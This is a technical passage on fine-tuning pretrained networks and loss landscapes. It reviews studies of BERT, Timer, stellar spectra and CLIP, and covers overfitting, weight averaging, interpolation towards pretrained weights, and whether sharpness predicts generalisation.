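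The choice of planes limits how far this agreement can be trusted. They extend so far from the pretrained weights that the distance covered by fine-tuning is only an eighth of their width, so most of the resemblance between the surfaces concerns weights that training never came near. If the test minimum were shifted by a tenth of the fine-tuning distance, the plots could miss it because the shift would be smaller than the grid spacing. The second axis comes from an unrelated task, so there is no reason to expect the test minimum to be displaced along it.

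Hao and colleagues judged the match by eye, without calculating a measure such as the shift gap. They also compared training loss with error rate, which does not measure overconfidence. The development sets are small, with about 280 examples for RTE and 410 for MRPC, so BERT's accuracies have standard errors of about 2.6 and 1.5 percentage points.

The difference in width is also less certain than it looks. One unit on the first axis is the distance the network's weights moved in training. If fine-tuning moved the weights less than training from scratch did, its plots cover a smaller region, which would by itself make the minimum look wider. However, Hao and colleagues normalised the axes in their one-dimensional plots, and the fine-tuned minima still looked flatter.

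A better check comes from an experiment with numbers. Hao and colleagues took the fine-tuned models, reset one group of BERT's 24 layers to its pretrained weights and measured development accuracy:

| Layers reset | MNLI | SST-2 | MRPC | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.54% | 94.04% | 90.20% | 75.45% |
| 0–7 | 86.73% | 93.69% | 87.99% | 73.29% |
| 8–15 | 84.71% | 93.12% | 80.15% | 70.04% |
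| 16–23 | 32.85% | 59.29% | 78.17% | 47.29% |

On MNLI and MRPC they also plotted the training loss for each group of layers. It was flattest along the lowest layers, and resetting the highest layers raised it sharply. The directions that matter for training loss therefore also matter for held-out accuracy. This is good evidence that the two correspond over large moves, but it cannot rule out a small displacement between them near the minimum.

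They also tested whether longer training would overfit. After the usual five epochs on MRPC, they trained for another twenty, and development accuracy stayed about the same. A plot shows the weights staying close to where they were after five epochs, in a region of low error. Each point's second coordinate is its total distance from the first axis, in any direction, so the distances are informative. As with other projected paths, however, the colours do not show the error of the actual weights.

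### Failed runs and overfitting

BERT sometimes does badly on small datasets, and Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) showed in *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT* that overfitting does not cause the worst cases. They fine-tuned BERT-large 25 times on each of several datasets, changing only the random seed. With the standard recipe of three epochs, the average accuracy on RTE was 50.9%, below the 53% that a model would get by always giving the more common answer. They call a run failed if it does no better than this baseline.

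In the failed runs on RTE, the training loss stayed close to $\ln 2\approx0.693$, the loss from giving both answers a probability of one half. These models had not learned the training examples, so they could not have overfitted them. The gradients reaching BERT's lower layers almost vanished, and by the end of training were nearly a hundred times smaller than in a successful run.

Mosbach and colleagues then plotted the training loss over the plane through the pretrained, failed and successful models, using 128 training examples. The failed model was in a valley with a high training loss and a small gradient, and a barrier separated it from the successful model. The valley looked much the same on RTE, MRPC and CoLA, a set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A failed run can therefore also end in a flat region, but its high training loss is enough to detect the failure without plotting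 the test loss.

Part of the trouble came from the optimiser, Adam, which sets the size of each step from running averages of past gradients. The averages start at zero, and Adam normally corrects for this, but the standard BERT recipe left the correction out. With Adam's usual settings, this omission makes the first step about three times as long as intended and the tenth more than six times as long. Restoring the correction, or training for longer at a lower learning rate, made fine-tuning much more stable.

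To separate the effect of little data from that of few training steps, Mosbach and colleagues cut several datasets down to 1,000 examples. The clearest figures are for SciTail, a set of sentence pairs drawn from science questions:

| Training on SciTail | Mean development accuracy | Standard deviation over 25 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| All 23,596 examples, 3 epochs | 95.1% | 0.4 |
| 1,000 examples, 3 epochs | 69.8% | 17.9 |
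| 1,000 examples, 71 epochs | 87.5% | 0.9 |

The last row has about as many training steps as the first. Longer training recovered 17.7 percentage points of the drop, and the remaining 7.6 are due to having less data. Someone who compared only the first two rows would attribute the whole drop to the smaller dataset.

Their own recipe, which uses the corrected optimiser and 20 epochs, raised the average on RTE to 67.3%, about the same as the best of the 25 standard runs. Across 450 models fine-tuned on RTE with various settings, development accuracy did not fall even when the training loss was as low as $10^{-5}$.

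This is evidence against overfitting as measured by accuracy, but not as measured by loss, which they did not report for the development set. If a model with a training loss of $10^{-5}$ were equally confident on the development set but wrong on a third of it, its average loss there would be 3.8, far worse than the 0.693 it would get by giving two labels equal probability. The real model is probably less confident on unfamiliar sentences, but its development loss could still have risen steeply.

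Successful runs with almost the same training loss also differed noticeably in development accuracy, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points on RTE under the new recipe. Some of this spread may be noise from the small development set, since models of equal true accuracy would vary by about 2.8 points if their mistakes were independent. But such models tend to get the same hard examples wrong, so real differences in generalisation probably remain. Models with equal accuracy can also behave differently, as BERT models trained on MNLI do on sentence pairs built to defeat simple rules.

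### Timer, where more data made fine-tuning worse

A clear case of overfitting requires a low training loss and a high held-out loss. Zhang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Lost in the Non-Convex Loss Landscape*, report both for Timer, a transformer pretrained on a large collection of time series. They fine-tuned all its weights to predict the next 96 values of a series from the previous 672, using mean squared error as the loss. They also trained the same architecture from scratch.

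The mismatch is clearest on three datasets. ETTh1 records an electricity transformer's load and oil temperature every hour, ETTm1 records them every 15 minutes, and Weather contains 21 measurements taken every 10 minutes during 2020. With all the training data, direct fine-tuning reached the lowest training loss on each dataset but had a higher test error than training from scratch. The last column of this table shows the results of a remedy that blends the pretrained weights with random ones before fine-tuning.

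| Dataset | Share of training data | Test error, fine-tuned | Test error, from scratch | Test error, blended and fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 1% | 0.387 | 0.563 | 0.365 |
| ETTh1 | 25% | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.351 |
| ETTh1 | 100% | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.355 |
| ETTm1 | 1% | 0.383 | 0.534 | 0.364 |
| ETTm1 | 25% | 0.305 | 0.333 | 0.298 |
| ETTm1 | 100% | 0.313 | 0.309 | 0.295 |
| Weather | 1% | 0.156 | 0.240 | 0.154 |
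| Weather | 25% | 0.147 | 0.163 | 0.144 |
| Weather | 100% | 0.161 | 0.153 | 0.144 |

Scarce data cannot be the explanation, because pretraining helped most when data were scarcest. Training from scratch did better only with three quarters or more of the data. On all three datasets, the fine-tuned model's test error was higher with all of the data than with a quarter of it. Fine-tuning on a quarter of the data also beat training from scratch on all of it.

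One possible reason is the number of training steps. Zhang and colleagues trained for ten epochs, measured the test error after each and reported the best result. They observed that the fine-tuned models had converged by the end of the first epoch. The first epoch has four times as many steps with the full dataset as with a quarter of it, so the model may already have passed its lowest test error before the first measurement. Measuring the error several times within that epoch would test this. Changes in the series over time could also contribute, because the test period in these datasets normally comes after the training period.

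Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that Timer overfitted during pretraining and ended in a sharp, uneven part of the loss surface, where fine-tuning gets stuck in poor local minima. In their plots, the loss has steep bumps around the pretrained weights but looks smooth around randomly initialised ones.

An optimiser getting stuck would explain a high training loss, as in the failed BERT runs, but Timer had the lowest training loss of the three methods, so its optimiser fitted the data well. If the shape of the loss surface is responsible, it must have led training to a minimum that generalises badly, which is a different problem from failed optimisation.

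Other researchers have reported overfitting in this field. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Scale Finetuning for Encoder-based Time Series Foundation Models*, attribute it to fine-tuning methods that ignore the different time scales in a series. *SIFT* (2026) describes models that learn spurious patterns and become very sensitive to small changes in the input. But not every pretrained model overfits. In *This Time is Different* (2025), fine-tuning a model called Toto improved its forecasts clearly on ETTm1 and Weather and modestly on ETTh1. That comparison is with Toto before fine-tuning, not with the same network trained from scratch.

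### Does a smoother surface explain the gain?

The remedy, smoothed full fine-tuning, replaces the pretrained weights $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ with a mixture before training starts:

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=\alpha\,\theta_{\text{pre}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{random}}$$

Zhang and colleagues chose $\alpha$ from 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. With all the data, the test error was lower than with direct fine-tuning by 4% on ETTh1, 6% on ETTm1 and 10% on Weather. It was also lower than with training from scratch. The improvement held for all four random seeds, and the method also helped seven other time-series models on most datasets. If test results guided the choice of $\alpha$, the method had more chances to get a low test error than direct fine-tuning did, but the gains are consistent enough that this is unlikely to explain all of them.

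Whether smoothness causes the gains is much less clear. The mathematical argument assumes that the curvature at the mixture is a weighted average of the curvatures at the two ends:

$$H(\theta_{\text{start}})\approx\alpha\,H(\theta_{\text{pre}})+(1-\alpha)\,H(\theta_{\text{random}})$$

Zhang and colleagues derive this from a quadratic approximation, but a quadratic has the same Hessian everywhere, so the curvature could not differ between the two ends. A loss that isn't quadratic can have higher curvature between two points than at either of them. For example, a loss with curvature $w(1-w)$ has zero curvature at $w=0$ and $w=1$ and positive curvature everywhere in between.

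The argument that random weights lie in a flat region also has a gap. It relies on a large ratio $\mathrm{Tr}(H)/\lVert H\rVert_F$, where $\lVert H\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the Hessian $H$. Multiplying the Hessian by 1,000 makes the curvature 1,000 times as large but leaves this ratio unchanged. A high ratio indicates that most of the curvature is positive and spread over many directions, but the curvature can still be large. The experiments do not fill the gap, because they show smoothness in plots and do not measure the Hessian before and after blending.

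SAM, which aims for flat regions, lowered the test error of direct fine-tuning by only about 1% on ETTh1, ETTm1 and Weather, and stochastic weight averaging did not help on ETTm1 or Weather. These results are some indirect evidence against flatness as the reason, although neither method changes the starting point.

Blending the pretrained weights with noise of variance 1, instead of the usual random initialisation, raised the error on ETTm1 from 0.31 to 3.88. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the random weights must come from a flat region, but the size of the noise is a simpler explanation. In a layer with 1,000 inputs, Kaiming initialisation, one of the standard schemes, draws weights with a standard deviation of about 0.045. The noise was 22 times as large and would swamp the pretrained weights even at $\alpha=0.9$.

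Blending also improved the forecasts before any fine-tuning, lowering Timer's error on ETTh1 from 0.454 to 0.399, so easier training cannot explain this improvement. Blending may help by shrinking the output layer's weights and therefore the forecasts, which would lower the squared error if the forecasts were too large.

Blending also seems to help training itself, since a better starting point does not explain all of the gains. Two of the other models, MOIRAI and Sundial, forecast 720 steps ahead less accurately after blending on every dataset tested. Fine-tuning from the blended weights still gave better results than direct fine-tuning on most of those datasets.

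Warm-starting is an older method that is almost the same as fine-tuning. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained one ResNet-18 on half of CIFAR-10 and then on all of it, and another on the full set from random weights. Both fitted the training images equally well, but validation accuracy was 74.4% for the warm-started network and 78.0% for the randomly initialised one. Warm-starting did little harm to logistic regression, whose loss has no separate valleys, so the starting point probably influences which solution a deep network reaches.

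Ash and Adams's remedy, called shrink and perturb, multiplies every weight by a number below 1 and adds a little noise. Zhang and colleagues' mixture does the same to any weight whose random initial value averages zero. Ash and Adams explain the benefit by the size of the gradients, without reference to smoothness. In the network trained in two stages, new images produced much larger gradients than familiar ones, and shrinking the weights made the two similar in size. Timer's fine-tuning data are all new, so this explanation may not apply to it exactly. Shrinking also makes a classifier less confident while changing few of its decisions, and this too could affect later training.

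Zhang and colleagues did not compare their method with shrink and perturb. A useful experiment would shrink the weights without adding noise, add noise without shrinking the weights, and measure the curvature each time. If test error fell without the loss surface becoming smoother, smoothness could not explain the improvement.

### Surfaces for 79 metal-poor stars

Fine-tuning can also improve the average result while harming a small group. Zhao, Ting and colleagues (2026) found this in *Generalization from Low- to Moderate-Resolution Spectra with Neural Networks*, when estimating stars' iron content from their spectra. They pretrained a small network on about 90,000 spectra from LAMOST, a Chinese telescope survey, and fine-tuned it on 2,069 from another survey, DESI. Only 243 of the 2,069 stars were metal-poor, meaning they had less than a tenth of the Sun's ratio of iron to hydrogen.

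They compared LoRA, full fine-tuning and a residual head, a small network that corrects the output of the frozen original model. The scores below are $R^2$ values on 5,539 held-out stars, averaged over five runs. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting the group's average for every star in it.

| Method | All stars | Metal-poor stars | Other stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.873 | 0.678 | 0.833 |
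| Residual head | 0.923 | 0.636 | 0.904 |
| LoRA | 0.922 | 0.571 | 0.904 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.923 | 0.329 | 0.911 |
| Training from scratch | 0.880 | −0.736 | 0.878 |

The three fine-tuning methods perform almost identically overall, but they differ greatly on the metal-poor stars, where all three do worse than the original network. The test set contains only 79 such stars, so the individual scores are uncertain. Zhao and colleagues suggest that LoRA and full fine-tuning change the network's internal features to suit the majority of stars.

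More fine-tuning data did not fix the problem. Full fine-tuning scored 0.501 on metal-poor stars when trained on 100 stars, 12 of them metal-poor, but only 0.329 when trained on all 2,069 with the same proportions. The residual head scored between 0.60 and 0.64 throughout. The mix of stars probably matters more here than their number. Metal-poor stars make up about an eighth of the training examples, so a change that improves predictions for the other stars can lower the average loss even if it worsens predictions for the metal-poor ones.

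Zhao and colleagues plotted the loss on the 79 metal-poor test stars around the pretrained weights, along two random, filter-normalised directions. LoRA's lowest loss was higher than the residual head's and was farther from the pretrained weights. Full fine-tuning's lowest loss was also some distance from the pretrained weights, but the surface around those weights was shallower. The pattern held for all but one of five random seeds. For that seed, LoRA had the lowest minimum of all the methods, but it was much farther from the pretrained weights.

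They interpret LoRA's distant minimum as a sign of overfitting to the majority, which fits the scores but does not follow from the plots alone. The lowest point on each plot is the best of 441 positions on a random slice, and training did not reach it. Distances also cannot be compared between plots, because the LoRA and residual-head plots vary only the weights each method adds, while the full fine-tuning plot varies all the model's weights.

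There is no training surface for comparison, so the plots cannot show how far apart the training and test minima are. To find out, one could measure the loss along the line from the pretrained to the fine-tuned weights for each method, separately for metal-poor and other stars in both the training and test sets. If the explanation is right, the loss on the metal-poor test stars should start to rise while the average training loss is still falling.

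## CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet

Unlike the stellar plots, *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) shows training loss as well as test error. It plots both for CLIP, an image classifier, over the same plane of weights, with test error measured on images similar to the training images and on images from other sources. The team also released about 70 fine-tuned copies of CLIP, which other researchers have used to test whether flatness predicts accuracy.

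CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image encoder $g$ and a text encoder $h$, trained on images from the web with their captions. Training raises the similarity $\langle g(x),h(s)\rangle$ between an image $x$ and a caption $s$ for matching pairs relative to mismatched ones. To classify a new image, one writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and picks the class whose caption is most similar to the image. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no training on the task. The pretrained weights are therefore already a working classifier, so a line from them to the fine-tuned weights has a usable model at both ends.

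ImageNet contains about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Five other test sets use ImageNet classes but different images:

- ImageNet-V2 is a reproduction of the original test set.
- ImageNet-R has paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 classes.
- ImageNet-Sketch has sketches.
- ObjectNet shows objects in varied scenes and shares 113 classes with ImageNet.
- ImageNet-A has natural photographs that an older network, ResNet-50, misclassified.

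Accuracy under shift means the average over these five sets.

### Three surfaces over one plane

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of CLIP, ViT-B/32, on ImageNet twice, for ten epochs each time. One run used a learning rate of $3\cdot10^{-5}$, and the other used either the same rate with a different random seed or a rate ten times smaller. The pretrained model and the two fine-tuned ones define the plane.

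Both test surfaces are basins, and none of the three models is at the lowest point of either. Weights between the models, which training never reached, give better classifiers. As in the CIFAR plots, the training surface shows loss and the test surfaces show error rates, so only the two test surfaces are directly comparable.

*Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* gives numbers for a similar plane. The method starts from pretrained CLIP and two fine-tuned copies, evaluates a few dozen mixtures of their weights, and keeps the most accurate one on a chosen dataset. Every mixture lies in the plane through the three models. This table shows how the best point depends on the dataset used to choose it, with accuracies measured on separate images:

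| Dataset used to choose | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 79.46% | 30.58% | 65.49% | 46.40% |
| ImageNet-A | 76.35% | 35.71% | 71.50% | 48.28% |
| ImageNet-R | 71.31% | 35.80% | 71.50% | 46.78% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 77.21% | 35.71% | 71.33% | 48.70% |

The point with the highest ImageNet accuracy is 5 to 6 percentage points less accurate than the best available on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. The other three points have almost equal accuracy on those two sets, although their ImageNet accuracies differ by up to 6 points. Accuracy can therefore be nearly constant across a region on one test set and vary clearly on another. The search tried too few mixtures to find the exact minima, but the differences are far too large for that to explain them.

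### Averaging the fine-tuned models

Stochastic weight averaging combines copies from one training run. Wortsman and colleagues instead averaged models from separate runs, all starting from the same pretrained weights. They fine-tuned CLIP 72 times, choosing the learning rate, weight decay, number of epochs and data augmentation at random. The uniform average is the mean of all the models. The greedy average leaves out models that do not help:

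1. Set aside about 2% of the ImageNet training images for validation.
2. Rank the models by validation accuracy and start with the best one.
3. Add the next model to the average, and keep it only if validation accuracy does not fall.
4. Continue to the end of the ranking.

The greedy procedure kept five models.

| Model | ImageNet | Under shift |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model on ImageNet | 80.38% | 47.83% |
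| Second-best single model | 79.89% | 43.87% |
| Uniform average | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy average | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Ensemble (average of all models' outputs) | 81.19% | 50.77% |

The two best single models differ by half a point on ImageNet and by four points under shift. Across the whole pool, *Model soups need only one ingredient* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies from 75.0% to 80.4% on ImageNet and from 36.7% to 50.7% under shift. The best model under shift scored only 78.1% on ImageNet, so choosing by ImageNet accuracy would not have selected it. The uniform average did better under shift than any single model, and finding it required no shifted images.

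Part of the benefit of averaging may come from moving back towards the pretrained weights. If two fine-tuned models are each a distance $r$ from the pretrained model, in directions separated by an angle $\phi$, their average is $r\cos(\phi/2)$ from it, or $0.71r$ at a right angle. Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging two models improved accuracy more, relative to the mean of the two models' accuracies, when the angle was wider. They measured accuracy over ImageNet and the shifted sets together.

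They also derived when an average of weights should do better than an ensemble, which averages the models' outputs and has to run every model. For two models, with a share $\alpha$ for one of them,

$$L_{\text{average}}-L_{\text{ensemble}}\approx\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\left(-\frac{d^2L_{\text{average}}}{d\alpha^2}+\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}_x\operatorname{Var}[\Delta f]\right)$$

Here $\beta$ rescales the outputs for calibration, and $\Delta f$ is the difference between the two models' outputs. The variance is over classes, weighted by the averaged model's probabilities. Upward curvature of the loss between the models favours averaging the weights, so averaging would have no advantage over the ensemble if the loss between them were flat. The variance term favours the ensemble, but it is small when the models agree or the averaged model is confident. The approximation tracked the measured differences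 well once Wortsman and colleagues excluded the highest learning rate, $10^{-4}$.

Averaging depends on the models being in the same basin. With learning rates of $10^{-4}$ or more, error rose along the line between two fine-tuned models, and the greedy procedure often rejected models trained at these rates. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which averages of separately pretrained language models did little better than chance, while averaging after continued pretraining from shared weights slightly outperformed ensembles. But shared pretraining does not guarantee a gain. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) reports mixed results from averaging models that differ in a single fine-tuning setting. For BERT, Wortsman and colleagues' greedy average improved on the best single model by at most 0.7 points on four text tasks.

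Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested all 2,415 pairs from a pool of 70 CLIP models. Many merged models were worse than the better member of their pair, both on ImageNet and under shift. Improvement on both came mainly from pairs whose updates pointed in similar directions, which seems to contradict the earlier finding that wide angles help. But they compared each result with the better model instead of the pair's mean, and they used a merging rule called Model Stock, which multiplies the average update in each layer by

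$$\lambda=\frac{2\cos\phi}{1+\cos\phi}$$

This factor is 0.67 for a cosine of 0.5 and 0.18 for a cosine of 0.1. The rule therefore returns a poorly aligned pair almost to the starting weights, where accuracy was 75.4% on ImageNet and 46.2% under shift, so the rule itself could cause much of the drop. As separate evidence for alignment, they built a greedy average that selected models by alignment instead of validation accuracy, and it performed about as well as the original.

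### Interpolating back towards the pretrained weights

A single fine-tuned model can also be improved by moving it back along the line it came from. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, call this WiSE-FT and use the weights

$$\theta(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pretrained}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

They recommend $\alpha=0.5$ when nothing is known about the shifted data. These are the results for a larger version of CLIP, ViT-L/14:

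| Test set | Pretrained | Halfway | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 86.8% | 86.2% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5% | 79.5% | 76.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0% | 89.4% | 79.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9% | 64.7% | 57.9% |
| ObjectNet | 69.1% | 71.1% | 63.3% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7% | 79.9% | 65.4% |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.4% | 76.9% | 68.6% |

The halfway model is more accurate than both endpoints on all six sets. Between the halfway model and the fine-tuned model, ImageNet accuracy changes by only 0.6 points, while accuracy under shift drops by 8.3 points. ImageNet accuracy alone therefore gives little reason to prefer either model. Fine-tuning helped on only one shifted set, ImageNet-V2, which is the most like ImageNet, so the damage depends on how the new images differ from the training images.

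The case where only the last layer is fine-tuned suggests why mixing works. Mixing the weights is then the same as mixing the two models' outputs. Wortsman and colleagues found that, in this case, the pretrained model was more confident on the shifted sets and the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet, so the mixed output tends to follow whichever model is more reliable on the data. When all the layers are fine-tuned, mixing the weights is no longer equivalent to mixing the outputs, and Wortsman and colleagues leave open how the ImageNet and shifted loss surfaces are related.

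Applying WiSE-FT to the uniform and greedy averages of separate runs, by interpolating them back towards the pretrained weights, raised accuracy under shift further. Both averages also gave a better trade-off between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift than interpolating any single model in the pool. Averaging must therefore have some benefit beyond shortening the distance to the pretrained weights, because interpolating a single model shortens it too.

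WiSE-FT is still a common baseline. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that, with a mid-sized CLIP, it scores 81.7% on ImageNet and averages 64.4% over four of the shifted sets.

### Learning rate and distance from the pretrained weights

The learning rate strongly affects how much accuracy fine-tuning loses under shift. For ViT-B/16, the mid-sized CLIP model, Wortsman and colleagues found that raising the rate from $10^{-7}$ to $3\cdot10^{-5}$ increased ImageNet accuracy by 5 points and reduced accuracy under shift by 8. After ten epochs, models trained at $3\cdot10^{-6}$ and $3\cdot10^{-5}$ differed by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points under shift. ImageNet accuracy is therefore a poor guide to choosing the learning rate if the model will be used on other kinds of image.

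This is probably because larger steps take the weights further from the pretrained ones and change the features CLIP learned from its much larger dataset. Some of those features may matter a lot for sketches or sculptures but little for ImageNet photographs, so losing them would barely raise the training loss.

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) shows this in a small network with 100 input features. Pretraining gives weight to one set of features, and the fine-tuning task needs a different set. Fine-tuning with large learning rates erased many of the pretrained features that the new task did not need, while fine-tuning with small ones fitted the new task and kept the network closer to its pretrained weights.

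*Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports similar behaviour in CLIP itself. After full fine-tuning on EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset, CLIP kept 55.0% of its zero-shot accuracy on another dataset at the smallest learning rate, but only 3.7% at the largest. With LoRA, CLIP lost less zero-shot accuracy while reaching comparable accuracy on the new task. Each comparison covers only four learning rates, and the decline was steady in three of four cases.

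*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that a fixed small learning rate, which earlier researchers had recommended to limit forgetting, severely reduced language models' performance on the new task. The paper's method instead takes small steps on batches with a high loss and larger steps as the model fits the new data better.

Distance also cannot be the whole explanation. In the ViT-B/32 pool, accuracy under shift was 46.2% for the starting model and 50.7% for the best fine-tuned one, so moving away from the start can help even on shifted images. Wortsman and colleagues also added a penalty $\lambda\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{pretrained}}\rVert^2$ to the training loss. No penalty strength matched WiSE-FT's best trade-off, although both methods keep the weights closer to their starting values.

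*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports that the distance between models' weights is an imperfect guide to robustness, and that the difference between their functions is a better one. Large weight changes can alter few predictions, as the rescaled ReLU networks showed, and a small change along a steep direction can alter many.

*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a case in which changing the pretrained features helped. Models trained on one kind of image, such as clip art, reached 73% accuracy on other kinds after full fine-tuning and 61% after training only the last layer. For the large CLIP model, training only the last layer did better, with 72.6% accuracy under shift compared with 68.6% after full fine-tuning. Keeping the pretrained features probably helps only when they already suit the shifted data.

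The direction of the update matters as well as its length. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues developed MonoSoup, which edits a single fine-tuned model without any data. It splits each layer's update into a few strong directions and many weak ones, then multiplies the two parts by different factors that add to 1. Both parts shrink, so the edited model is closer to the pretrained weights, as with WiSE-FT.

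| Model from the pool | ImageNet, before | ImageNet, after | Under shift, before | Under shift, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best under shift | 78.11% | 78.29% | 50.67% | 51.60% |
| Worst under shift | 76.53% | 78.55% | 36.71% | 44.21% |
| Best on ImageNet | 80.38% | 80.03% | 47.96% | 49.95% |
| Worst on ImageNet | 74.99% | 77.76% | 38.64% | 46.54% |

The table shows the version with a fixed dividing line between strong and weak directions. Accuracy under shift rose for all 70 models, and the weakest gained most. Removing the weak directions entirely lowered accuracy both on ImageNet and under shift, even when the remaining part contained 95% of the update's squared size. Interpolating an edited model back towards the pretrained weights gave a better trade-off than WiSE-FT alone, so shrinking every direction equally is not the best way to move back towards those weights.

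### Measuring sharpness across the pool

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, used the same pool to test whether flatter models generalise better. Their measure, adaptive sharpness, limits each weight's change to a fraction $\rho$ of its own size. In its worst-case form, it is

$$S_{\max}^{\rho}(w)=\mathbb{E}_S\left[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\rho|w_i|}L_S(w+\delta)-L_S(w)\right]$$

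where $S$ is a random batch of training examples, here 256 images. In their main comparison, $\rho$ was 0.002, so no weight could change by more than 0.2%. The average-case form replaces the maximum with random noise whose standard deviation is proportional to each weight.

Adaptive sharpness solves the rescaling problem. In the two-weight ReLU network, the loss was $(w_1w_2-1)^2$, and equivalent minima had largest eigenvalues of 4, 200 and 20,000. Increasing both weights by 10% raises their product from 1 to 1.21, so the worst-case adaptive sharpness at $\rho=0.1$ is $0.21^2\approx0.044$ for all three minima.

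The measure still falls when a classifier becomes more confident. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also computed it with logit normalisation, which divides the outputs $f_1,\dots,f_K$ for the $K$ classes by their standard deviation:

$$\tilde f_k=\frac{f_k}{\sqrt{\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^K(f_j-\bar f)^2}}$$

Here $\bar f$ is the mean output. Multiplying the last layer by 10 multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by 10, so the rescaling no longer affects the sharpness.

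To compare sharpness with test error, they used Kendall's correlation $\tau$, the share of model pairs ranked in the same order by sharpness and by test error minus the share ranked in opposite orders. $\tau$ is 1 if sharper models always have higher error, as the usual argument for flat minima suggests, and $-1$ if flatter models always do. They compared 72 models, including the one from which fine-tuning started. If the two rankings were unrelated, $\tau$ would have a standard deviation of about 0.08 from chance alone.

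| Test set | $\tau$, with logit normalisation | $\tau$, without |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| ImageNet-V2 | −0.10 | 0.08 |
| ImageNet-R | −0.39 | −0.51 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | −0.28 | −0.18 |
| ImageNet-A | −0.41 | −0.58 |
| ObjectNet | −0.47 | −0.51 |

On ImageNet, sharpness hardly helped identify the better models. On ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, flatter models tended to have higher error. A value of $-0.58$ means that the flatter model did worse in 79% of pairs.

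The negative correlations depend somewhat on the measure. With logit normalisation and the largest average-case noise tested, the correlation was 0.26 on ImageNet-R and 0.23 on ImageNet-A. But no version of sharpness had a correlation above 0.20 with ImageNet error, so none of them predicted that error well.

Fine-tuned CLIP models do not fit all their training images, and away from a minimum, worst-case sharpness measures the slope of the loss as well as its curvature. To check whether this explains the CLIP results, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 from random weights, and kept only those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, sharper networks had higher test error. Across all the ResNets, however, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 with logit normalisation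 and $-0.36$ without. For the transformers, it was as low as $-0.68$. Distance from a minimum is therefore not enough to explain the CLIP results.

### Why flatter CLIP models did worse under shift

The learning rate probably explains much of the negative correlation. In the CLIP pool, models trained with higher learning rates tended to be flatter and had higher error on the shifted sets. Flatness and poor accuracy under shift can therefore occur together without one causing the other.

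The same mechanism can produce the opposite result in networks trained from random weights. These networks have no pretrained features to lose, and a high learning rate often improves their generalisation, so flatness goes with lower test error. In both cases, a correlation between sharpness and error may mainly reflect whether a high learning rate suits the task.

Comparing sharpness and error among CLIP models fine-tuned at the same learning rate could separate the effect of flatness from that of learning rate. This pool of models is poorly suited to that comparison because the other settings also vary at random, leaving no clear groups. The results refute the claim that flatter fine-tuned models reliably generalise better, but they do not show that flatness itself worsens generalisation.

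Results differ again for another collection of models. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) compares ways of fine-tuning convolutional networks and finds that flatter models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of $-0.68$ between final accuracy and a measure that is higher for sharper minima. Low learning rates preserved the pretrained network's flatness, while freezing layers made the network much sharper, so the fine-tuning method could again affect both flatness and accuracy.

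Andriushchenko and colleagues also use a simple model to argue that no single measure of sharpness suits every dataset. The model predicts $\langle x,\beta\rangle$, where each entry of $\beta$ is the product of two trained weights. With a suitable scaling and uncorrelated inputs, average-case sharpness at a minimum is proportional to $\sum_i|\beta_i|$ and worst-case sharpness to $\max_i|\beta_i|$. Compare two solutions:

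| $\beta$ | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,0,0,0)$ | 1 | 1 |
| $(0.5,0.5,0.5,0.5)$ | 2 | 0.5 |

The solution that uses one input has lower average-case sharpness, while the one that uses all four has lower worst-case sharpness. Average-case sharpness is the better guide when only a few inputs affect the true answer, and worst-case sharpness is better when many do. Knowing which case applies therefore means knowing a good deal about the answer before measuring any sharpness.

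Some researchers are still looking for a better general measure. Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, measure how unevenly the curvature of one layer is spread over its directions. Their measure is

$$-H_a=-\frac{1}{1-a}\log\sum_i\left(\frac{\lambda_i}{\mathrm{Tr}(H)}\right)^a$$

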